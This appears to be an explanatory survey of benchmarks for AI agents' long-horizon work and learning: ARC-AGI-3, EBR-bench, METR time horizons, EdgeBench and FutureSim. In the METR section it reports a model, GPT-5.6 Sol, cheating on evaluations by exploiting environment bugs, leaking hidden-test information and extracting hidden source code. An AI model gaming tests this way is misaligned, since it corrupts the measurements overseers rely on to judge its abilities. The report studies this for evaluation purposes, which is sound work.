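The argument for a common harness is that people can build their own intelligence into a custom one. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a handwritten harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Zeng and colleagues built a more general harness, called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks them against what has happened and plans inside the program. They report about 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without retraining either model. ARC Prize has not verified this result. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 also tried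 it and the better score counted.

According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer. He accepts that differences between providers' settings make comparisons less equal, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. This distinction seems sensible. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about how a puzzle works, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the complete system can solve these games.

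Astra's result in the standard harness still matters to anyone comparing models from different companies. Its result with OpenAI's features is more relevant to a customer who will use those features. It is a mistake to compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's features to Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

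### EBR-bench, a complex game played many times

ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests what an agent learns within one short game. EBR-bench, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in July 2026, tests whether an agent gets better at a long game by playing it repeatedly. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch chose it because it is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and because it uses cards and text rather than complicated images.

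Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes. It can complete up to 21 objectives but has to discover them itself. At launch, agents played 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones.

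Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat across 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Part of the problem was tactical. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted 7.7 rounds, not much longer than a player making random moves, who lasted 5.3.

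The agents also explored too little. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck might be able to score twice as much as the worst. Epoch distinguishes 32 basic types of deck, but each agent used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them.

Poor notes cannot explain the whole failure. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the agents had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

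Later results did show improvement. From late July, Epoch AI compared an agent's best result in the last two of 10 playthroughs with its best result when it had only two playthroughs in total. Epoch calls the difference a learning score, and it is similar to the gain described in earlier sections. At first, the scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more.

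These gains call for some caution, because the harness affects scores here too. Epoch AI found that letting an agent's context grow longer before compaction lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and raised Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Outside auditors concluded in July that the test might measure continual learning but gave agents too little help to show it. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether agents do this on their own.

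GPT-6 Astra improved the scores most, reaching a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single powerful card, according to Epoch AI's researcher profile page, *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player in Epoch's study of 15 volunteers used the same card. Earlier models had also played it, but none had discovered how much it could do. Epoch banned the card in September because it let players avoid most of the decisions the test was meant to measure.

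The ban shows how openness can conflict with scoring. Astra's strategy was legal and effective, and finding it may have been the kind of discovery an open-ended test should reward. But the strategy also made the score a poor measure of everything else in the game. Epoch removed one of the agent's options to make the score more informative. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so their earlier results are probably still comparable.

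### Why the two tests diverge

The two tests gave similar results at first. The three models that failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers all scored 1.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Later, the best systems almost completed ARC-AGI-3, but practice at Earthborne Rangers still added only two to five objectives out of 21.

But the two results measure different things. An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects everything that helps an agent finish quickly, including skills it had before the game began. Developers have been able to study the format since March and may have trained models on similar games. The learning score in EBR-bench subtracts most of that prior skill. Total scores on the two tests are more alike, since the leading models' average at Earthborne Rangers had also passed the median human player's by the time Astra was released.

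The speed and clarity of feedback probably matter as well. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can test an idea with one action and see the result immediately. In Earthborne Rangers, trying a different deck takes a whole playthrough, and a bad result may be due to the deck, the tactics or the order in which the cards came up. With only eight practice playthroughs, an agent has few chances to separate these causes. It also compacts its context several times in each playthrough, so it can use a lesson from the first playthrough in the tenth only if the lesson is still in its notes.

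The game's complexity alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In October, Epoch reported that leading models won more than 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, another long card game, at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win at all. But Slay the Spire is much better known than Earthborne Rangers, so the models may have learned more about it in training.

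Researchers could test these explanations by running two copies of an agent on the later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game, one that keeps what it learned on the early levels and one that starts with no experience. If the two did almost equally well, the high scores would come more from general puzzle-solving skill than from learning between levels.

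## What counts as a long horizon

Researchers measure horizons in several units, and a run can be long in one and short in another. The examples below come from the card game Earthborne Rangers, from FutureSim and from EdgeBench, a test that the Chinese technology company ByteDance published in July 2026.

| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | How long a person would need for the task | Two to four hours for a playthrough of Earthborne Rangers |
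| Running time | How long the agent works by the clock | At least 12 hours for a task in EdgeBench |
| Actions | The agent's steps, such as tool calls | About 4,000 in the longest FutureSim runs |
| Tokens | The text that passes through the model | 12.4 million in one FutureSim run |
| Simulated days | Time that passes inside the test | 88 in FutureSim |

### The same run in different units

The number of simulated days is a poor guide to how much an agent does. Every FutureSim run covers the same 88 days, but Goel and colleagues counted from about 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls per run, or between 6 and 45 a day. In their first trials, models from DeepSeek and Qwen made forecasts on the first day and then only advanced from one day to the next, until the researchers changed the prompts. A 500-day run of CEO-Bench, a simulated business, doesn't necessarily involve more than five times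 as much work as a FutureSim run.

An agent can also run for a long time without making progress. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI had Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. After an explosion destroyed its best equipment, the agent spent several hours doing almost nothing but growing potatoes.

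Actions vary in size. An action in BALROG is usually a single move in a game, while a FutureSim agent can use one action to run a whole program.

Tokens are probably the most useful unit for judging how much an agent has to remember. GPT-5.5's FutureSim run contains 12.4 million tokens, about 12 times what a million-token context window can hold, so most of that material has to leave the model's context before the run ends.

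A large total in any of these units may also come from many short tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into independent pieces. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

Tests of adaptation fall between these cases. Forty agents could divide up the 40 database questions in Continual Learning Bench, but each would have to discover the odd table names for itself. Although each question is short, an agent that answers all 40 can build up experience along the way. *EdgeBench* (2026) lists the benchmark's horizon as "short" because it goes by the length of a single task, but the length of the whole sequence also matters for adaptation.

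### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of horizon uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code in one go and look up less information.

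To calculate the horizon, METR gives people and agents the same tasks. There are more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. We can write the curve as

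P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)ᵏ)

where h is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is two hours and k is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

A model's success rate averages 50% at its time horizon, but it can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

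In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the 50% threshold leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have followed a similar trend, but it considers 99% horizons impractical. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

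A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how much the model improves with experience. An agent attempts each task six times, but the attempts are independent, so it can't use what it learned in one attempt in the next.

Learning within a task can still affect the result. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Kwa and colleagues think horizons have grown mainly because models have become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use. But like most static benchmarks, the measure counts only the end result.

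The people METR hires are also new to the work. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and says that someone familiar with a project would often need less time. A time horizon therefore compares AI systems with people when both are new to a project, and leaves out the time that an experienced employee saves by knowing it. That saved time is a large part of what a test of adaptation should measure.

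### Readings beyond the longest tasks

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails enough of the harder tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

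A further problem, cheating, affected the next reading. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. On one task, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

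| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting an attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved the task honestly. Excluding such attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and extends the interval to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

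METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead relied on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since extended the test. The full title of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. The exponential trend continues on tasks whose results a program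 can check.

Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models have still made some progress on this work. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and rated those from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

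The longest human completion times are estimates, which are hard to avoid when a task might take weeks. Adding longer tasks can therefore raise the test's upper limit but still leave the exact horizon uncertain.

Some critics think the larger problem is the kind of task being measured. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than people infer from METR's chart. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A horizon of 12 hours on well-specified software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do 12 hours of an employee's ordinary work.

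### EdgeBench measures the score during a run

EdgeBench tracks an agent's score as it works on a single task, with at least 12 hours allowed for each task. Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, built the 134 tasks, which cover six fields. The table includes the average score, out of 100, for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main experiment.

| Field | Tasks | Example | Feedback during the work | Opus 4.8 after 12 hours |
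|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Forecasting battery health | Checks on practice data | 48.5 |
| Software engineering | 36 | Designing a processor | Tests and speed measurements | 67.4 |
| Optimisation | 19 | Planning vehicle routes | Trial runs on sample cases | 36.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | Auditing suspicious insurance claims | Criticism based on grading criteria | 47.0 |
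| Formal mathematics | 13 | Proving the prime number theorem | A program that checks each proof | 55.0 |
| Games | 8 | Playing NetHack | The score of each game | 39.3 |

The agent gets feedback through two loops. In the inner loop, it can test its work any number of times with the tools in its own workspace. An agent that forecasts solar power might train a model, check it on practice data and adjust it. In the outer loop, it submits its forecasts to a separate system, which compares them with hidden data and returns a score or a diagnosis. The outer loop helps catch solutions that work only on the practice data. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

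*EdgeBench* reports an average of 57.2 hours of recorded expert effort per task, and a maximum of 320 hours, as evidence that the tasks are substantial even for experts. But the project's website (ByteDance Seed, *EdgeBench*, 2026) gives the same figures next to a description of experts reviewing and improving the tasks. It is therefore safer to treat the hours as a rough sign of difficulty than as human completion times like METR's.

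One 12-hour run shows how the loops work. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original detector data. Its first scored version got 42.8, and it then raised the score to 52.3, partly by breaking a mismatch in the signal into smaller problems.

The feedback showed that the largest remaining error was in the speed and distance of the two black holes that produced the wave. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent concentrated on this part and raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0. It then corrected smaller errors without changing the working core, and finished with an overall score of 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

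This is adaptation to feedback within one task, but the agent could submit its work every two minutes, and the judge scored five parts of it separately. Few jobs offer such frequent and precise feedback, so EdgeBench probably shows how agents learn under favourable conditions.

### The learning curve

Each model attempted every task three times, which produced 402 curves per model. The researchers averaged these curves and fitted the following formula:

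S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

S(t) is the average of the best scores achieved by hour t. Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and β (beta) controls how steeply it rises around that point. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it looks like a stretched S on a logarithmic time axis.

Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Solving the formula for these three scores gives an Smax of about 54.3, a tmid of about 0.83 hours (50 minutes) and a β of about 1.06. For 12 hours, it then gives

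S(12) = 54.3 / (1 + (0.83/12)^1.06) ≈ 54.3 / 1.059 ≈ 51.3

which matches the score Opus achieved. With the same values, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points. The ceiling applies to the conditions of the experiment, and a different harness or more detailed feedback might raise it.

The formula starts at zero, so a good first submission counts as progress even if the model already knew how to produce it. Much of the early rise is therefore not learning. In the gravitational-wave run, 42.8 of the final 67.0 points came with the first scored version.

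ByteDance Seed also proposes an explanation for the shape. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, such as passing a test or finding a useful fact, each of which makes related ones easier to reach. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned, then

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much the agent must search. Solving this equation gives the formula above. The formula may fail if everything depends on a single obstacle, or if tasks differ too much in when and how quickly agents make progress.

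### Whether the curve is a law

The paper calls the formula a scaling law and reports an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but this result is less impressive than it sounds.

The curves track the best score so far, so they can't fall. An agent that ruins a good solution in the tenth hour keeps its earlier score. The scores also have an upper limit, so progress has to flatten eventually.

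An agent that learns nothing could produce the same shape. Suppose it submits an unrelated solution every 50 minutes, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 54.3. After n submissions, its best score averages 54.3 × n/(n + 1). Because n is the elapsed time divided by 50 minutes, this equals Smax / (1 + tmid/t), which is ByteDance's formula with β = 1. After 10 hours and 12 submissions, this agent's best score would average 50.1, while Opus scored 50.9.

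The gravitational-wave run shows that real agents do not work like this. But we cannot tell from a good fit to the formula whether an agent learned or made many independent attempts.

Averaging also makes the curves smoother. On single tasks, agents often make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. The law fits steadily better as the researchers average over more tasks, and they describe it as a regularity of the whole group. It might help predict the average result of many projects, but it is a poor guide to when one project will succeed.

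Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The paper compares the typical error of five formulas, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Formula | Error |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The first four each have three adjustable parameters, and the straight line has two. The results are good evidence that progress slows even on a logarithmic time axis. But a difference of 0.008 points is no reason to prefer the log-sigmoid to the log-probit, so it gives little support to the theory behind the log-sigmoid. The researchers accept that the data do not show which type of S-curve is best, and they prefer the log-sigmoid partly because of that theory.

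The formula works better for forecasting. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour curves with a typical error below one point for all five models. But the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, which left little room for large errors. The formula also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, with an R² of at least 0.993. EdgeBench's estimate that learning speed doubles every three months is based on the points models gain in two hours, so it doesn't depend on this formula.

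### One long run against six fresh starts

To separate learning from luck, the researchers compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files, results and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, and only the best result counted.

The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, even though both had the same total time and the restarted agent had six chances to get lucky. The 6.9-point difference is much stronger evidence of learning than any of the curves. It also shows that these tasks are long in METR's sense, because splitting the work into independent pieces made the result worse.

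The fresh starts still reached 84% of the continuous run's score, so Opus needed no more than two hours of accumulated experience for most of what it achieved on these tasks.

The 6.9 points may also include benefits other than knowledge. Each fresh agent had to read the instructions again and build a first working version, which left less time for improvements. It also lost any unfinished work. If an agent has written half of a large program after two hours, keeping the files would help even if it remembered nothing about writing them.

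A third group of runs could separate these effects by keeping the files but erasing the conversation and notes every two hours. If that group scored close to 43, most of the advantage would come from the saved work. The comparison also covers only one model and about an eighth of the tasks, so other agents may gain more or less from working continuously.

### What a longer context adds

Another experiment tested Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with context limits of 200,000 and one million tokens. In both cases, the model could also store information in files.

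The version with the longer context led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after 12. Files and summaries evidently did not make up for a smaller context.

The paper takes this as a sign that a longer context helps an agent retain its experience. But the lead was larger at two hours than at 12. If retention were the whole explanation, we might expect the lead to grow as the agent with the smaller context dropped more of its history. The longer context may help most near the start, for example by letting the agent keep both the task materials and its first results in context. The agent with less context may then catch up slightly as both approach the limits of their performance.

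Context length may also explain Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 in the main experiment. Opus mostly ran with a one-million-token limit and scored 51.3, while GPT-5.5 ran with 256,000 tokens and scored 48.4. The 2.9-point difference is smaller than the 4.4 points Opus gained from the longer context on the 42 tasks, so it may not reflect a better ability to learn.

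## FutureSim, a test that replays real news

Goel and colleagues published FutureSim in May 2026. Each run starts on 24 December 2025 with a list of questions about world events, and the agent has to keep its forecasts up to date as the situation changes every simulated day. The agent may wait weeks to find out whether a forecast was right. An EdgeBench task, by comparison, stays the same for 12 hours, and the agent can get a score for its work every few minutes.

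### One simulated day

Suppose the simulated date is 10 February 2026. The agent's workspace has a file that lists each question, the rule for settling it and the agent's latest forecast. The workspace also has folders of news articles published up to that date. One open question is who will become Nepal's next prime minister.

The agent chooses which questions to work on. For the Nepal question, it might search for news about the candidates. The search tool matches articles by meaning and keyword, and returns five passages of 512 tokens each. The agent can also open whole articles, write notes or run its own programs.

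The agent then submits up to five possible answers, each with a probability. In a sample forecast on Goel and colleagues' project page, GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah 34%, Khagendra Sunar 18%, Sushila Karki 12%, Kulman Ghising 8% and Gagan Thapa 5%. The remaining 23% covers everyone it didn't name. The agent can change its forecast on any day until the question resolves, meaning its answer becomes known.

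When the agent finishes for the day, it calls the next_day() function. The environment then adds the next day's articles and shows the correct answer and the agent's score for any question that has resolved. The Nepal question resolved in early March, and the answer was Shah. An agent that had given him too low a probability could look for the reason and apply the lesson to other elections.

### Why agents can only forecast

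An agent in FutureSim can predict Nepal's election but can't influence it. If it could publish an article that changed people's votes, the next day's real news would still describe a world where nobody had read the article. The designers would have to work out what would have happened instead. They could ask a language model to invent the events, but the test would then measure how well agents adapt to that model's idea of the world.

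Forecasts avoid this problem because they don't change the archive. Every agent gets the same real events, and researchers can rerun the three months with a different model, memory or search tool. A live test would take three months each time, and no later model could repeat it under the same conditions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also notes that live tests are realistic but slow, while replays are fast but can reveal the answers.

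Researchers can run a simulated world more than once, which gives it an advantage over real history for testing forecasts. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The paper proposes running the game many times from the same starting position and comparing each forecast with how often the event happened. If a city falls in 70 out of 100 runs, 70% was the right forecast. In real history the city either falls or doesn't, so a forecast of 70% may have been right even if the city survived. With real events, researchers therefore need many questions to tell whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

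Goel and colleagues credit the idea of using real time as the source of change to a 2021 paper by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues on how language models cope with text from later periods, and to Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark by Huaxiu Yao and colleagues of changes in data over time. Unlike these earlier works, FutureSim requires agents to look for information and forecast what will happen next.

### The questions and the articles

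All 330 questions come from Al Jazeera news articles. A language model read more than 10,000 of these articles and wrote questions that could be answered from them, worded as if nobody knew the answers yet. About 3% of the articles led to a question that passed every check. The method comes from *Curating the Future*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which used such questions to train a forecasting model.

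International politics accounts for 28% of the questions, conflict and war for 24%, and sport for 23%. The questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models in the experiments.

Many candidate questions failed because the answer was available too early. One asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over the spread of measles. The official notice naming Mexico appeared in January, but GPT-5.5, with access to the web, judged that public evidence already pointed clearly to Mexico in November 2025, so the question would have tested whether an agent could find old news.

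The researchers also removed questions that models could answer confidently from material published before June 2025. They removed others that models still got wrong in April 2026 with the whole web available, because the recorded answers might be wrong. The remaining questions should be hard to answer before the events and easy to answer afterwards.

Questions written from news reports may favour events that happened, because reporters seldom cover things that didn't happen, such as a post being left unfilled. Goel and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by forecasting answers such as "no new appointment", although such caution is often sensible in ordinary life. An agent that worked out how the questions were written could score higher in FutureSim without understanding the world any better.

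Agents can research the questions using 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. About 7.12 million are available on the first day, and 244,000 arrive during the simulation, or roughly 2,800 a day.

### Keeping the future out

Leakage occurs when information from after the simulated date reaches the agent. Choosing events after the models' knowledge cutoffs keeps the answers out of the weights, but the agent could still find them on today's web, even through an ordinary search engine with a date filter.

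Goel and colleagues discovered the problem when they tried the search service Brave. One question asked which country would win silver in the women's downhill skiing at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent searched for the favourites and limited the results to pages dated no later than that day. Brave returned a fan-written wiki page dated 9 January, whose preview named all three medallists, including Germany's Emma Aicher in second place. Someone had evidently updated the page after the race, but it still had its old date.

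In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how common such leaks are. For two weeks in September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After the questions resolved, they repeated the searches with date filters. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results virtually stated the outcome. Date filters also drop undated pages that a forecaster could have read at the time.

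The order of search results can leak information too. A page about an unknown candidate may rank highly today because he later won. Tao and colleagues avoid both problems by replaying results they saved while the questions were still open.

FutureSim instead uses articles from Common Crawl News, an archive that saves dated copies of news pages, so later edits to a page don't change the saved copy. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no web access. It receives only articles published up to the current date in the simulation, and its search tool has the same limit. To rank articles, the tool uses a model that compares their meaning with that of the search. This model finished training in mid-2025, before the events, so knowledge of them can't influence the ranking.

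FutureSim depends on the archive's dates being correct. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same source for a similar replay and warns that an article with too early a date could still reveal later events. FutureSim's agents also search a limited set of articles with one small search tool, so they don't see what a person searching the web in January 2026 would have seen. This makes the test less realistic, but the conditions are the same for every model.

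### The scoring rule

FutureSim reports accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the agent's most likely answer is correct, and a Brier skill score, which also depends on the probabilities. For one question,

score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − r(o))²

Here p(o) is the probability the agent assigned to answer o, and r(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The sum covers all the answers the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out.

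Goel and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. The table gives their two examples and the two extreme cases:

| Forecast | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahawks 55%, Chiefs 25%, 49ers 10% | 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² | 0.725 |
| No forecast | 1 − 1² | 0 |
| Chiefs 55%, Bills 20%, Seahawks 15%, 49ers 10% | 1 − 0.55² − 0.20² − 0.85² − 0.10² | −0.075 |
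| Chiefs 100% | 1 − 1² − 1² | −1 |

The third forecast includes the Seahawks, the right team, but scores slightly worse than making no forecast, because most of its probability is on the wrong team.

The rule rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks the Seahawks have a 60% chance, has no idea who else might win and reports a probability p for the Seahawks alone. Its expected score is

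0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 × (1 − 1 − p²) = 1.2p − p²

which is highest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.36. If the agent exaggerates and reports 100%, the expected score falls to 0.20.

An agent that knows very little can still avoid a negative average score. If its probabilities match how often its answers are right, its expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities, which can't be negative. An average clearly below zero therefore means the agent's probabilities were wrong, usually because it was too confident.

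The agents are told to maximise their score summed over time, so a good forecast is worth more if it is made early. An agent that holds a forecast worth 0.4 for the whole time a question is open gets the same total as one that abstains for the first half and then holds a forecast worth 0.8. The published curves instead show how good the current forecasts are on each simulated day.

### Results for five agents

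Goel and colleagues tested five models, each in its developer's standard harness or one recommended for the model. GPT 5.5 in Codex did best by a large margin, answering about 25% of the questions correctly (roughly 82 of 330). A blind guess would almost never be right, because the agent has to come up with its own answers.

GPT 5.5 was also the only model whose Brier skill score started above zero. Claude Opus 4.6 started lower and improved considerably. The three open-weight models scored below zero in their default harnesses, which is worse than they would have scored by submitting nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved during the simulation because it revised almost every forecast, and GLM 5.1 improved little because it revised the fewest. Qwen3.6 Plus answered only 36.7% of the questions, and its score got worse as it became more confident in its existing forecasts.

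Even the best agent, GPT 5.5, was overconfident. It assigned a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, compared with 3.7% for GLM 5.1. Some agents treated lessons and explanations in their own notes as established facts, which led to more confident mistakes later.

The researchers then improved the harnesses. The new version shows the agent how much of its context it has used, clears the context each day, stores notes on individual questions separately from general lessons, and suggests a daily work routine. With these changes, the open-weight models' scores rose above zero, and Opus 4.6 gave more reliable probabilities than it did in plain Claude Code.

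GPT 5.5's Brier skill score was far below zero when it did no reasoning before acting. The score rose with each level of reasoning effort up to "high", and the next level brought no further improvement.

Goel and colleagues published results for only these five models. Newer ones would probably forecast better, judging by separate tests. On Bench to the Future 3, where agents answer 2,386 resolved questions using saved web pages, FutureSearch lists average errors (lower is better) of 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.120 for Claude Opus 5. FutureSearch built the benchmark and ranks its own system first, at 0.116. Epoch AI leaves that entry out of its chart because the system combines several runs instead of testing a single model.

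In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have exceptionally good forecasting records. Two months later, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These results suggest that the 25% figure no longer reflects how well AI can forecast, but they don't show whether newer agents are better at maintaining hundreds of forecasts for three months.

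### What each control isolates

All the models became more accurate during the simulation, but that alone doesn't show that they learned how to forecast. A question about an election gets easier when the first results come in. Ye and colleagues measured this effect by having agents answer the same questions on several dates. In one condition, the researchers erased everything the agents had learned on earlier dates. The average error still fell from 0.670 over the first third of an event to 0.606 over the final third, but it stayed flat when the agents had no access to news.

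Goel and colleagues therefore ran several controls. The first three rows of the table use GPT 5.5, whose accuracy in the normal simulation was 24.8%.

| Change to the test | Result | What the comparison mainly isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No new articles after the first day | Accuracy of 17.9% | Belief updating from fresh news |
| Each question asked afresh the day before it resolves | Accuracy of 31.2% | What the agent loses by working through the period in order |
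| The same, but with articles from one fixed search | About half of 31.2% | The agent's skill at searching |
| No ability to write or read notes | Lower scores for all three models tested | The value of memory |
| All agents start with Qwen3.6 Plus's first forecasts | No agent reaches a Brier skill score of zero | Willingness to give up bad forecasts |

GPT 5.5 gave about 23 fewer correct answers when the news was cut off. Its Brier skill score also became negative, because it kept raising its confidence without new evidence. This control is the clearest evidence that the agent updated its beliefs, since its final forecasts were better when it could read about what had happened. The control doesn't show whether the agent found general patterns in the news.

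Asking each question afresh is close to a stateless run because the agent had no earlier forecasts or notes. It could use the same articles that the agent in the simulation could have read by that date. It was still right 6.4 points more often than the agent in the simulation, so the gain from experience, in the terms used earlier, was negative.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of experience, because the fresh agent could give all its attention to one question at a time, while the agent in the simulation had to manage hundreds and may have neglected some that were about to resolve. The researchers' improved harness reminds agents to check those questions, but this comparison used plain Codex. Running it again with the reminder would help show how much of the gap comes from poor attention and how much from holding on to old forecasts. The fresh agent also did better only on accuracy.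 Its Brier skill score was about the same as the other agent's, because it spread its probabilities poorly among the possible answers.

The memory control removes all of an agent's notes, so it can't separate two kinds of adaptation. Some notes may record a specific fact, such as that Nepal's vote is on 5 March, which helps the agent update one belief. Others may record a general lesson, such as that officials usually miss their deadlines, which helps with many questions. The improved harness already stores the two kinds of notes separately, so researchers could erase only the general lessons and see whether the score falls.

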